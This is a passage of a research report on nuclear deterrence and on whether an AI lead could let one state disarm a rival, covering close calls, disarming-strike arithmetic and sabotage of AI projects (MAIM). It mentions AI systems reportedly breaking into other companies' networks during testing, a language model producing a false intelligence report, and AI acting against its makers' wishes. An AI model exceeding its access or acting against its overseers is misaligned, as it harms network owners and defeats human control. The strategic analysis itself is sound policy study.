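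Challengers with nuclear weapons succeeded 20 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for those without them. After Sechser and Fuhrmann adjusted for conventional strength, the stakes and other factors, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Nuclear challengers did no better even against opponents without nuclear weapons. They also didn't seem to take more risks, since 78 percent of them made some show of force, compared with 74 percent of non-nuclear challengers.

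Nuclear states' threats do not seem to fail because their demands are harder. Sechser and Fuhrmann found that 51 percent of nuclear states' threats concerned territory or leadership, compared with 72 percent of other states' threats. Many of the failures involved demands that the target could have met with little loss. In 1968, for example, American threats failed to make North Korea release the USS Pueblo, a captured spy ship.

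Sechser and Fuhrmann think nuclear weapons are poor tools for taking things. A bomb can destroy a disputed city but can't occupy it, and using one would turn much of the world against the attacker. A defender whose survival is at stake might accept that backlash, but a challenger who wants a province or a change of policy usually has too little to gain. On this account, nuclear weapons are better at protecting a group's existing share than at enlarging it or recovering what the group has already lost.

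Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, objected that most of these episodes had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. They counted only ten compellent threats since 1945 that included an explicit or implied threat to use nuclear weapons. About 30 percent succeeded, at least in part: the American threat to Japan in 1945, American and Soviet threats during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and the second of two Soviet threats to China in 1969. Three successes out of ten would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent.

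Downes and Glaser also pointed out that the targets of nuclear threats are not a random sample. A government that expects such a threat and isn't prepared to face it will usually give in early or avoid the crisis. The governments that do end up being threatened are unusually determined, so a threat may fail against them even if nuclear weapons strongly influence everyone else. Japan was different because it didn't know about the bomb when it went to war.

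No study of deterrence can count the threats that worked perfectly, because in those cases the attacker never made a plan for historians to find.

Crises between nuclear states provide little evidence that larger arsenals help. Matthew Kroenig studied 20 such crises and found that the side with more nuclear weapons was more likely to prevail. Higgins and colleagues, in *Survivability Not Superiority*, recalculated the uncertainty in that result and found that it was no longer statistically significant. They tentatively found that success was more consistently associated with having a force that could survive an attack than with having a larger one. This agrees with Wohlstetter's argument, but they warned that nuclear crises are too rare to support firm conclusions.

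### Attacks on nuclear-armed states

Israel had almost certainly built nuclear weapons by October 1973, when Egypt and Syria attacked it. Whatever the two governments knew or suspected about these weapons, it did not deter them from starting a war that killed more than 2,500 Israeli soldiers. But they attacked the Sinai Peninsula and the Golan Heights, which Israel had occupied since 1967, and did not invade Israel itself. Nuclear weapons may explain that limit, though Egypt also had a conventional reason for it. Its army planned to stay within range of anti-aircraft missiles near the Suez Canal.

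Argentina had no nuclear weapons when it seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in April 1982. Its military rulers expected Britain to accept the loss of a distant territory with fewer than 2,000 inhabitants. Britain demanded a withdrawal, Argentina refused, and Britain retook the islands with conventional forces, losing 255 military personnel. Britain's nuclear weapons did not deter the invasion, and there is no sign that they deterred a larger attack, since Argentina had no means of attacking British cities.

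Nuclear weapons did not deter India or Pakistan from fighting the Kargil War in 1999. The war began after Pakistani soldiers, many posing as militants, crossed the Line of Control that divides Kashmir and occupied mountain positions overlooking an important Indian road. India drove them back with infantry, artillery and aircraft, in fighting that killed more than a thousand people. But India's government ordered its forces not to cross the line.

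Even that restraint is hard to attribute to nuclear weapons. Kapur cited India's army chief, who said that political leaders wanted international support for their position. Ganguly thought that an angry public and an approaching election would have outweighed foreign opinion, so Pakistan's bomb must have been the main reason. Bailo and Goldsmith compared the two explanations and concluded that the available evidence couldn't settle the matter.

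India showed less restraint in May 2025. Gunmen had killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir, and India blamed Pakistan. India fired missiles at what it called terrorist sites, including some in Pakistan's Punjab province, outside the disputed region. Over the next few days the two countries attacked each other with drones, missiles and artillery, and India struck several Pakistani air bases. They agreed to a ceasefire on May 10, and neither had sent an army across the border to take territory.

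India's own nuclear weapons may have emboldened it, as Park's *Nuclear Opportunism* would suggest. Or India may have acted despite Pakistan's weapons because it judged that it could punish Pakistan without threatening Pakistan's survival. Either way, India had become willing to launch attacks that it had avoided in 1999. A state can't assume that its deterrent will always prevent the same actions.

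In the war in Ukraine, nuclear deterrence seems to have worked best between Russia and NATO, which never fought each other directly. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and warned other countries not to interfere. NATO governments refused to send troops into battle or enforce a no-fly zone, largely because they feared nuclear war with Russia. Russia avoided attacking the supply routes for Western weapons inside NATO countries.

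Russia's threats did not stop NATO members from giving Ukraine tanks, missiles and intelligence. *The Wars Nuclear Weapons Don't Prevent*, an Irregular Warfare Initiative podcast episode about Atwell and Logan's study, discusses Ukraine as an example of such indirect conflict. The threats also did not fully protect Russian territory. Russia has the world's largest nuclear arsenal, and Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its soil in the 1990s, but Ukrainian troops invaded Russia's Kursk region in August 2024 and seized part of it. In June 2025, Ukrainian drones hit long-range bombers that were part of Russia's nuclear force.

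None of these wars ended with the conquest of a nuclear state, as the French doctrine of proportional deterrence would predict. But Argentina and Ukraine could not have conquered their opponents, and the other attackers may not have wanted to. The wars are therefore better evidence that nuclear weapons fail to protect outlying possessions than that they protect the homeland.

### Two near-failures

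In October 1962, American aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. President Kennedy imposed a naval blockade and demanded that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, remove the missiles. On October 27, American ships found the Soviet submarine B-59 near Cuba and dropped small explosive charges to make it surface. The United States had told Moscow that it would use this signal, but the message apparently never reached the submarine. Its crew had been out of contact for days, its batteries were low, and men were fainting from the heat. The Americans didn't know that the submarine also carried a nuclear torpedo.

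One officer on board said that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun and ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be on that submarine, helped persuade him to surface instead. Other veterans have disputed parts of this story, including how close Savitsky came to firing. On the same day, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without Moscow's permission, and another American plane strayed into Soviet airspace.

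Kennedy and Khrushchev reached a settlement the next day. The Soviet Union would withdraw its missiles, and the United States promised not to invade Cuba. Kennedy also secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. Both leaders had feared war, as deterrence theory predicts, but Khrushchev had little influence over a submarine that was out of contact with Moscow.

The second near-failure began with a false alarm. On September 26, 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet command center for early-warning satellites. Relations with the United States were very bad, and a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner a few weeks earlier, killing 269 people. Petrov's system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five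 missiles, that the system was new, and that ground radar showed nothing. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected by clouds for rocket engines.

Petrov couldn't have launched a missile himself. If he had reported an attack, his superiors might have waited for radar data and also concluded that the alarm was false. The incident was still dangerous because Soviet leaders would have had only minutes to decide. CNAS's *How Nuclear War Could Start* (2025) lists a faulty computer report of incoming missiles as one way a country might come to retaliate for an attack that never happened.

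These incidents imply a rough yearly risk, but the estimate depends on a guess about how likely each was to cause a nuclear war. If each had a 10 percent chance, and there was no other danger in the 77 years from 1949 to 2026, the average risk was about 0.26 percent a year, or one in 385. If each had a 1 percent chance, it was one in 3,850. Kennedy reportedly thought the chance of war in 1962 had been between one in three and even. If he was right, that crisis alone contributed an average of 0.4 to 0.6 percent a year.

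The true number of close calls is probably larger. The story of B-59's nuclear torpedo became widely known only in 2002, and Petrov's only after the Cold War, so governments may still be keeping other incidents secret. Averages also obscure large changes from year to year, and the danger in 1962 is weak evidence of the danger today. Scouras called the study of close calls a "necessary, but incomplete and uncertain, guide to the future." Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) recommends using forecasts to understand and manage escalation, but forecasters have to rely on much the same history.

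### Why decades of peace are weak evidence

If the yearly risk of nuclear war were constant and each year independent of the others, the chance of avoiding it for *n* years would be (1 − risk)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to the past 77 years and the next 100.

| Yearly risk | Chance of no nuclear war in 77 years | Chance of no nuclear war in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | 90% |
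| 0.5% | 68% | 61% |
| 1% | 46% | 37% |
| 2% | 21% | 13% |
| 4% | 4% | 2% |

The record makes a 4 percent yearly risk of nuclear war unlikely. But it is only weak evidence for a risk of 0.1 percent over one of 1 percent, even though a 1 percent risk would probably lead to a nuclear war within a century. Someone who began by thinking these two risks equally likely should now think the lower one only about twice as likely as the higher.

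Counting pairs of states instead of years makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Bailo and Goldsmith's 44 nuclear pairs went a combined 1,115 years without a nuclear war. If those years were independent, they would suggest a risk below about 0.3 percent a year for each pair. But the 44 pairs come from only ten states, and 25 of them, including allies such as Britain and France, had no military conflict at all. The rest share many of the same crises. In 1962, a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union would probably have involved Britain too, so the peace between Britain and the Soviet Union isn't separate evidence.

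The absence of nuclear war may be weaker evidence of low risk than it seems, because a war would have left fewer people to study the record. If any nuclear war would have killed everyone, every historian would see a past without one, whatever the risk, so the record would provide no evidence about that risk. A real nuclear war would probably leave many survivors, but a milder effect might remain. If a war would have left only a tenth as many people, and each possible history is weighted by the number of people in it, the record would favor a risk of 0.1 percent over 1 percent by a factor of only 1.1 instead of 2. Philosophers disagree about whether this weighting is correct. Close calls partly avoid the problem because people can still count them in a world that survived, but those people see only the incidents that ended well.

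There is even less evidence about the weapons' actual use. The European Leadership Network notes that the only two nuclear attacks took place in one week, against one opponent and one type of target. Everything else that leaders believe about nuclear war comes from tests, models and imagination.

### Did rivals have time to adapt?

Deterrence may have lasted partly because no single invention arrived quickly enough to destroy it. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* attributes the absence of nuclear war to deterrence, luck and, above all, the speed of progress. Intercontinental missiles were a huge advance on bombers, but their components improved gradually, so rivals had time to protect their forces. According to the essay, if the United States had acquired a fully developed missile in the mid-1950s, while the Soviet Union still depended on bombers and had no nuclear submarines, American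 leaders would have been tempted to strike before the Soviet Union could diversify its forces. Soviet leaders, seeing this, would have been tempted to attack first.

The actual changes in nuclear forces took longer. The Soviet Union first tested an intercontinental missile in 1957, and the United States sent its first Polaris submarine on patrol in 1960. In 1970 the United States deployed missiles whose warheads could be aimed at separate targets, and the Soviet Union followed about five years later. By then both countries had submarines at sea, so the new warheads endangered missile silos but not the whole force.

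The speed of invention matters only relative to the speed of the response. If a dangerous new weapon appears every 15 years and a rival needs five years to counter it, the rival is vulnerable a third of the time. If new weapons appear every three years and a response still takes five, the rival is always vulnerable. If responses also become five times faster, the rival is again vulnerable a third of the time, but for one year at a time instead of five. Such short periods might be hard for an attacker to exploit. An essay from the Modern War Institute describes a long contest between hiding nuclear forces and finding them, and suggests that faster technical change could make any lead brief and hard to recognize.

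Slow progress can't be the whole explanation. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only nuclear power, yet it did not attack the Soviet Union. It had few bombs at first, the Soviet army might have overrun Western Europe, and Americans had just fought a world war. If these conditions restrained the United States before the Soviet Union could retaliate with nuclear weapons, they may also partly explain the peace that followed.

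### Would the same restraint apply to other weapons?

Some of the restraint that countries have shown with nuclear weapons depends on features that a new weapon might lack. Nuclear weapons destroy what an attacker might want to take, which is one reason Sechser and Fuhrmann think they are poor tools for coercion. A weapon that could disable a country's army but leave its factories intact would be more useful for conquest. The victim might also have less to retaliate with, and less motive to retaliate because its cities had not been destroyed.

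Rivals could also detect when another country became a nuclear power. According to the Modern War Institute essay, American and British aircraft detected the first Soviet test by collecting radioactive particles in paper filters, though some American officials still refused to believe it had happened. The first superintelligent AI, meaning an AI better than humans at every intellectual task, probably won't produce a comparable signal, according to the essay. A rival might therefore not know when to start protecting its forces, and an attacker might underestimate its victim's ability to retaliate.

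Nuclear deterrence has depended on people as well as weapons. Only ten states have built nuclear weapons, and their leaders had populations, cities and usually families to lose. In nearly eight decades, no nuclear state has faced an attacker that could restore its dead from backups. Arkhipov and Petrov had enough time to doubt what they were told, and neither wanted a nuclear war. A weapon that left only seconds to decide would have removed that safeguard, and a machine in Petrov's place might have passed on the alarm. The Modern War Institute essay adds that controlling nuclear weapons means controlling people, whereas an AI system might act against its makers' wishes.

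## Could a lead in AI remove a rival's ability to strike back?

The threat of retaliation deters an attack only if enough weapons would survive the attack to retaliate. A state with a large lead in AI might try to find and destroy a rival's weapons, disable the systems that send them orders, and shoot down whatever the rival still launched. No state can do this to a major nuclear power today. Analysts disagree about whether AI would make it possible and whether the rival could adapt in time.

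Below, A is the state that leads in AI and might attack, and B is the rival that relies on retaliation. Missile defense here belongs to A, which would use it to limit the damage from B's retaliation.

### Finding and destroying the weapons

Missile submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that a search would have to cover tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Seawater blocks radar, and a submarine's sounds are faint, distorted and mixed with the noise of commercial shipping. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. AI could help by combining weak signals from sonar, magnetic sensors, satellites and underwater drones. But A would need an enormous number of drones, and B could tamper with sensors in waters it controls. B could also jam signals, play recordings of submarines as decoys, or keep its submarines close to home, where it can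 protect them. Winter-Levy cited an analysis by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable second-strike force for at least 20 years.

AI is better suited to finding mobile launchers, the trucks that carry Russian and Chinese missiles along roads. The United States probably collects more satellite images than its analysts can study, and AI is good at recognizing vehicles in pictures. Lalwani described some cheap countermeasures in the same interview. B can cover roads with netting, build dummy launchers, and move the real ones at night or under clouds. B can do all of this without AI as good as A's.

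Missile silos can't be hidden, so their protection depends on thick concrete and the inaccuracy of A's missiles. Missiles were becoming more accurate long before modern AI. According to Pimpale, the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press found in 2017 that missiles had become much more precise since the Cold War, and further improvements could reduce the average error to a few meters. A precise missile can destroy a silo with a smaller warhead, which produces less fallout. Pimpale estimates that a disarming strike with such weapons might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. The lower death toll could weaken the moral reluctance that has helped restrain leaders so far, though greater accuracy wouldn't make B's submarines easier to find.

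The United States came closer to being able to disarm the Soviet Union in the 1980s than many people realize. Pimpale recounts in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that a secret government study in 1983 found that the new MX missile might, under generous assumptions, destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. Pimpale adds that the United States could track almost all Soviet missile submarines. Winter-Levy agrees that the US Navy was good at this for a time, because Soviet submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean, but he thinks it was never good enough for a disarming strike. Either way, the Soviet deterrent became much more vulnerable for a while, and the United States did not attack.

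### Cutting off the order to fire

A missile that survives is useless if nobody can tell its crew to launch it. The American system for deciding on a launch and sending the order has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars, command centers and radio links. Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that many of these parts are already vulnerable, so states rely on having several ways to do the same job. Better intelligence wouldn't help A much against some parts, such as a command bunker 700 meters underground, which may survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon even if A knows where it is.

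Winter-Levy thought hacking was the most plausible way for AI to threaten command systems, and the hardest to assess. AI systems have shown they can be good at it. As Biddle (2026) reports in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that their systems unexpectedly broke into other companies' networks during testing. Nuclear forces should be harder targets. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, point out that American nuclear weapons are not networked, so nobody can hack them directly, though the systems that transmit launch orders might be exposed. Nuclear states also protect themselves by running separate networks on different software, and some of their equipment isn't digital.

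An intruder would have to remain in B's network until the day of the attack. If B discovered the intrusion, it could repair the weakness or might conclude that an attack was about to begin. Even a successful intrusion might only delay B's response. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* treats a delay of minutes or hours as useful, because it would give A more time to hunt for the remaining weapons. But a delay wouldn't stop a crew that already had its instructions. British submarines, for example, carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed.

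### Intercepting what survives

Missile defense is weak today. According to Pimpale's longer essay, the United States has 44 interceptors, each with about a 55 percent chance of hitting its target. If it fired four at each incoming warhead, and their misses were independent, it would stop each warhead about 96 percent of the time. But it would run out of interceptors after 11 warheads, with only a 63 percent chance of having stopped them all, and a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

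AI could improve these odds by predicting where a warhead will go, telling real warheads from decoys, and helping engineers design lighter, more agile interceptors. But software that recognizes decoys has to learn from examples, and Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that B could hide what its decoys look like or stage misleading missile tests for A to observe. B can also build more missiles or deliver warheads by other means.

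A wouldn't need perfect defenses if its first strike had already destroyed most of B's weapons. Suppose B starts with 300 warheads. The table gives the chance that none reaches A, assuming each interception succeeds or fails independently.

| Chance of stopping each warhead | First strike destroys 95% (15 survive) | First strike destroys 99% (3 survive) |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.01% | 17% |
| 80% | 4% | 51% |
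| 95% | 46% | 86% |
| 99% | 86% | 97% |

A very good first strike and a very good shield could together remove B's ability to strike back, though neither is enough by itself. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that A probably couldn't destroy all of B's forces at once, but could plausibly destroy enough for A's defenses to handle the rest.

### How sure would an attacker have to be?

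Winter-Levy and Lalwani think that nuclear deterrence will probably survive, even if AI improves A's chances of a successful attack. Their main argument is that A would have to be almost certain of success before it attacked, and that it has no good way to become that certain.

One difficulty is that A must succeed against every part of B's forces within a short time. If A has a 95 percent chance against each of the submarines, mobile launchers, silos and command systems, and the four outcomes are independent, it has only an 81 percent chance of succeeding against all of them. To reach 95 percent overall, it needs almost 99 percent against each. A may also have to disarm B's allies. Pimpale notes, for example, that a country attacking a NATO member might have to disarm Britain and France too.

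A also can't rehearse its whole plan on B's real forces, because the trial might look like the start of an attack. It can test a sensor or an interceptor many times, but to be 95 percent confident that the plan fails less than 1 percent of the time, it would need about 300 successful trials of the whole plan in a row. Simulations would be only as good as A's knowledge of systems that B keeps secret. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Lalwani asked listeners to imagine telling a president that an AI system knew with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. The president would still have to wonder whether China had fooled the system.

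This argument protects B only if A's leaders have such doubts. In the break-even formula, the chance of disarming B is A's own estimate, and AI could raise that estimate without raising the true chance. A's leaders would then be no easier to deter than if the true chance had risen. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) warns that leaders under stress may trust a machine's analysis over their own judgment, even though AI systems often sound confident when they are wrong.

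The argument also assumes that A can't accept a small failure. Winter-Levy described a long dispute about this. Most academic theorists think that destroying 90 percent of Russia's weapons would achieve little, because the other 10 percent could still devastate the United States. American policy has long favored "damage limitation," on the grounds that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. Suppose that victory is worth 40 units to A whatever B does in return, and that A loses 5 units for each warhead that gets through. A would gain by attacking if it expected three warheads to arrive (a loss of 15), but not if it expected ten (a loss of 50). How much a government minds losing a city is a political question that can't be settled with better sensors. An attacker interested only in its long-run share of influence might hardly mind, so it wouldn't need to be nearly certain of destroying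 all its rival's weapons.

### Can AI make disarming a rival affordable?

Pimpale thinks a disarming strike has been out of reach because the satellites, drones and interceptors it requires would cost too much, not because it is physically impossible. He expects that by the mid-2030s AI could do most of the intellectual work in military research and production, cutting the cost of hardware by an order of magnitude. B's costs would stay the same if it lacked comparable AI.

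He illustrates this with the cost-exchange ratio. Suppose B can build another missile for $1 million and A needs a $10 million interceptor to stop it. B wins any contest of spending because A has to spend ten times as much. If the interceptor costs only $100,000, B has to spend ten times as much as A, so adding missiles, the simplest way for B to restore its deterrent, becomes a losing strategy.

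But the interceptor in this example becomes a hundred times cheaper, while Pimpale forecasts only a tenfold fall. That would bring its price to $1 million, and the ratio would no longer favor either side, though A might still win by being richer.

Even a tenfold fall in costs would be hard to achieve. Pimpale looked at the accounts of two space companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. They spent 28 to 48 percent of their total on research and development, and another 21 or 22 percent on administration and sales. The remaining 31 to 51 percent went on making and launching the products, including materials and technicians' wages. If AI eliminated the first two categories and left the last unchanged, total spending would fall by only half to two thirds. For a tenfold reduction, the cost of making and launching would also have to fall by about 70 to 80 percent.

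That may be possible, because a component's price includes its maker's spending on research and testing. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000 even though its parts may be worth only a few thousand. Paperwork and workers with security clearances also add to the cost of military hardware. Savings could therefore add up along the supply chain, but they would have to occur across most of it.

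B may have cheaper options than building missiles. If a convincing decoy costs $10,000 and A has to use a $100,000 interceptor on it, the cost ratio is again ten to one in B's favor. Much therefore depends on whether A's AI can tell decoys from warheads, which is more a problem of information than of production costs.

The same problem limits how certain A can be, however many interceptors it buys. Pimpale's longer essay describes a hypothetical system of about 100,000 interceptors in orbit, which would cost $1 trillion at $10 million each or $10 billion at $100,000 each. With so many, A could fire several at every target, so random misses would matter little. But if B found a decoy that fooled the interceptors' software, it would fool all 100,000. Producing interceptors cheaply would do little about a flaw they all share, and A might not discover such a flaw until the war.

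Pimpale's date could also be too early or too late. He assumed that in the early 2030s AI would complete software tasks lasting several days, but by late 2026 AI agents were already finishing many tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The design work could therefore take little effort well before the mid-2030s, though building and testing may not speed up as much. Pimpale acknowledges that even infinitely capable AI would have to wait for people to run experiments, and estimates that a country with a large enough lead would still need two to five years to prepare a disarming strike.

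### Who would have time to respond?

Tan's model of the race to artificial general intelligence assumes that whoever first deploys such a system and keeps control of it dominates everyone else, so rivals have no time to respond and cannot launch a second strike. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the outcome depends instead on whether threatened states can adapt as fast as AI progress turns into a military advantage, which is the same race as in the Cold War.

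B can respond only to what it notices. It would see a constellation of radar satellites or a network of ocean sensors years before either was complete, but software that found B's launchers in images A already collected might leave no sign. The most dangerous breakthrough for B may therefore be a modest-looking improvement in intelligence work. But better intelligence alone wouldn't give A the interceptors it needs to deal with weapons it missed. A might also hide some large projects. Pimpale suggests that it could disguise nuclear weapons in orbit as unrelated satellites, such as data centers in space, but the plan would fail if a spy exposed it.

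*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that deterrence gives states time, but that only those with their own AI can use it. China could probably use it well, because its AI industry could help it build new weapons, automate its factories and protect its leaders from manipulation, at least well enough to keep the United States unsure that a first strike would succeed. That doubt would give China more time to improve its forces, which would prolong the doubt, and so on until the pace of invention slowed. Russia lacks such an industry, so it would eventually run out of ways to respond. So would the smaller nuclear powers, which also have fewer weapons and fewer kinds of them.

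Lalwani lists cheap countermeasures that count against the strongest version of this claim. Russia doesn't need advanced AI to build dummy launchers or hang netting over a road. But each measure works only until A learns to see through it, and then B must think of another. Pimpale expects A to win this contest because better AI would let it respond to each new measure faster. Russia might also buy or borrow AI, though relying on a foreign system for its deterrent would create a new weakness.

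Goldstein and Salib describe a last resort that requires no advanced technology. The weaker state, B, could hide a stockpile of nuclear weapons in a remote part of its territory and threaten to detonate all of them. Enough explosions might cause a nuclear winter. Missile defense would be useless against this threat because B wouldn't need to launch any missiles. But carrying out the threat would harm B and every bystander along with A, so A might not believe it, and an accident could be catastrophic for everyone.

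Goldstein and Salib leave open whether AI will overcome nuclear arsenals. They think many writers assume that future AI can do anything, and they note that a bomb is an old and fairly simple device. If arsenals remain secure, a country that loses the AI race should still be able to defend its own territory, though it may lose proxy wars abroad. Vulnerable arsenals would make the world much more dangerous, whoever wins the race.

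### The danger before anyone can disarm anyone

If B expects to lose its ability to retaliate in a few years, it will start to prepare now, without waiting for proof that its deterrent is failing. Pimpale predicts that major powers would expand their arsenals, give their leaders less time to decide, and rely more on launch on warning, which means firing before the enemy's weapons land. They might also threaten each other's satellites and chip factories. Winter-Levy mentions other precautions, such as letting lower-ranking officers launch missiles in case an attack cuts off the capital.

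Each of these measures makes a disarming strike less likely to succeed, so B might reasonably adopt them. They also make accidental war more likely, since an officer can misread a situation and a warning can be false. If A's strike would have failed anyway, B takes on these risks without any benefit.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) makes the same point about crises. It reports James Fearon's view that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligent attacker. But B's leaders may not share his confidence, and even unfounded fears of a first strike could make them quick to fire. AI also makes it harder to judge who is ahead, because nobody can reliably measure what an AI system adds to an army the way they can count planes and missiles. A and B may each believe they would win, or B may start a confrontation without knowing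 that A has already compromised its networks.

AI can create false alarms as well as fear. Biddle describes a case, reported by CNN in September 2026, in which an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to write an intelligence report. The report falsely indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program, and American forces quickly prepared to intercept it by force. Boarding the ship would not necessarily have led to war, so the headline's claim that AI "almost started" one goes further than the evidence. But American forces did prepare a military operation against a nuclear power's ship because of a machine's error.

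The most extreme response to a failing deterrent is to attack while it still works. Powell's account of commitment problems explains why bargaining might not prevent this. Suppose that B holds 40 percent of the world's influence. It thinks there is a chance *q* that A will become able to disarm it, after which B would be left with 5 percent. On average, waiting would therefore leave B with

40 − 35q

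percent. If a war now would leave B with 20 percent on average, B does better by attacking whenever *q* is above 57 percent. Both sides might prefer a deal in which A promised to leave B at least 25 percent whatever happened. B would then never gain by attacking. But once A could disarm B, nothing would force it to keep the promise, so B has little reason to accept it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, think preventive war is especially plausible when states believe that AI will bring domination and the leader can't credibly promise not to dominate. Delaney considers one such promise in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. The leader could train its AI systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build a successor that lacks the same restriction. Its rival would need a way to check that the leader had done this,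 and the leader might not want to limit itself so tightly.

Governments had done little to reduce these pressures by September 2026, according to the Arms Control Association. The American, Chinese and Russian militaries were adding AI to their conventional forces and nuclear command systems. There was growing international agreement that a human must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, but there were no agreed definitions or means of enforcement. The association's article also urges nuclear states to stop planning for immediate retaliation, but a state that feared losing its weapons in a first strike would find this hard to do.

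### Threatening sabotage instead of retaliation

B's deterrent may fail if a rival gains a large enough lead in AI, so B could try to prevent that lead. In 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed that states threaten to sabotage any rival project that seems likely to produce superintelligence under one country's control. The sabotage could range from cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centers. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), and argued that something like it already exists and that governments should try to make it more stable.

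*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) describes the threat as preemption. It works differently from mutual assured destruction, despite the similar name.

| | Nuclear retaliation | Sabotage of an AI project |
|---|---|---|
| When B acts | After an attack | Before A has a decisive lead |
| What sets it off | Nuclear weapons hitting B, or a warning of them | B's judgment that A's project is too dangerous |
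| What it does to A | Destroys cities, forces or industry | Delays or destroys the project |
| What B must be able to do | Keep enough weapons through a first strike | Detect the project and reach it in time |
| Whether A must know who did it | Yes, if the threat is to deter A | No, according to Hendrycks and Khoja |

In this report's terms, MAIM is mainly deterrence by denial, since A is supposed to give up on a project that would fail. Retaliation after a nuclear attack comes too late to save what B wanted to protect, but sabotage could still save B's position, so B has a clear reason to carry it out.

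A group that falls behind in peacetime has nothing to retaliate against, even as its share of influence shrinks. But under MAIM, some kinds of peaceful growth are a reason to act, so MAIM might protect B's share as well as its survival. One of the main disputes about MAIM is whether this is deterrence or extortion. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, called such threats "unilateral and coercive." Hendrycks and Khoja replied that trying to dominate everyone with superintelligence is the coercive act, and that sabotage would be self-defense. Their reply is persuasive if A is about to gain total power, but much less so if A is only getting rich faster than B.

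Denial has its own drawback, because sabotage has to be very reliable. Suppose A must spend 10 units on a project that would bring it 100 if it succeeded. If the only penalty is losing the project, A gains by trying unless B has more than a 90 percent chance of stopping it. If B would also do 100 units of damage whenever it stopped the project, a 45 percent chance would be enough. Rehman's group and David Abecassis put the objection another way, arguing that a country loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it destroyed, so it may as well try.

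Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if A goes ahead. The threat would force A to spend money on protecting its data centers, which would slow its research. And if A ignored repeated warnings and minor sabotage, other countries would learn how determined it was. This is a reasonable case that MAIM could gain time, but gaining time is a more modest aim than stopping A.

### Seeing the project and knowing when to act

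B can't sabotage a project it doesn't know about. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states will often misjudge each other's progress. They can count chips and data centers, but a new algorithm may matter as much and is much harder to detect. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that needed far less computing power than they expected. Research also takes place in many laboratories at once, and a sudden advance might leave too little time to react. Spying closely enough to monitor A's project could let B steal its secrets, so A may treat the monitoring as hostile.

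B could make a disastrous mistake by missing a real bid for dominance, since it may never get another chance to stop one, or by being too suspicious and attacking a harmless project. Suppose B watches ten harmless projects and each year has a 5 percent chance of mistaking each one for a threat. Its chance of at least one false alarm is about 40 percent a year. Knowing this, A might strike at B's ability to carry out sabotage before B makes such a mistake.

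Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, add that MAIM has no equivalent of a nuclear explosion, which everyone would recognize as a reason to retaliate. AI improves gradually, so A can gain computing power in small steps, none of which seems worth a war, just as it could gain territory in the salami problem.

Hendrycks and Khoja proposed a red line: states should act against "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems do AI research with full autonomy and design their own successors. Abecassis feared that this could lead to superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for B to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that most projections say it would take months or years. They also argued that a red line need not be exact. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive,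 and no rival has shut down the American power grid.

In July 2026, leading technologists warned that they could be close to automating AI research, according to the Arms Control Association. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of this automation may already be visible, since AI systems now do a crucial part of the engineering behind new AI. A laboratory crosses Hendrycks and Khoja's line if AI does all of its research, but not if AI does half. Somewhere between those points, B would have to decide that a change in how a foreign company works justifies an attack.

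### Would sabotage lead to war?

A can threaten to retaliate for sabotage, which may make B's threat of sabotage less believable. Wildeford and Delaney cite a 2018 American policy statement that, by their account, allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer some risk of American domination to a serious risk of nuclear war. A could also move its data centers underground or spread its computing over many sites, so that an attack would probably fail.

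This makes MAIM depend partly on the nuclear deterrence it is supposed to protect. If both sides have secure nuclear forces, B has less reason to fear A's AI and more reason to fear the consequences of attacking it. If B's forces are becoming vulnerable, B has more reason to use sabotage, but A has less reason to fear what B might do next.

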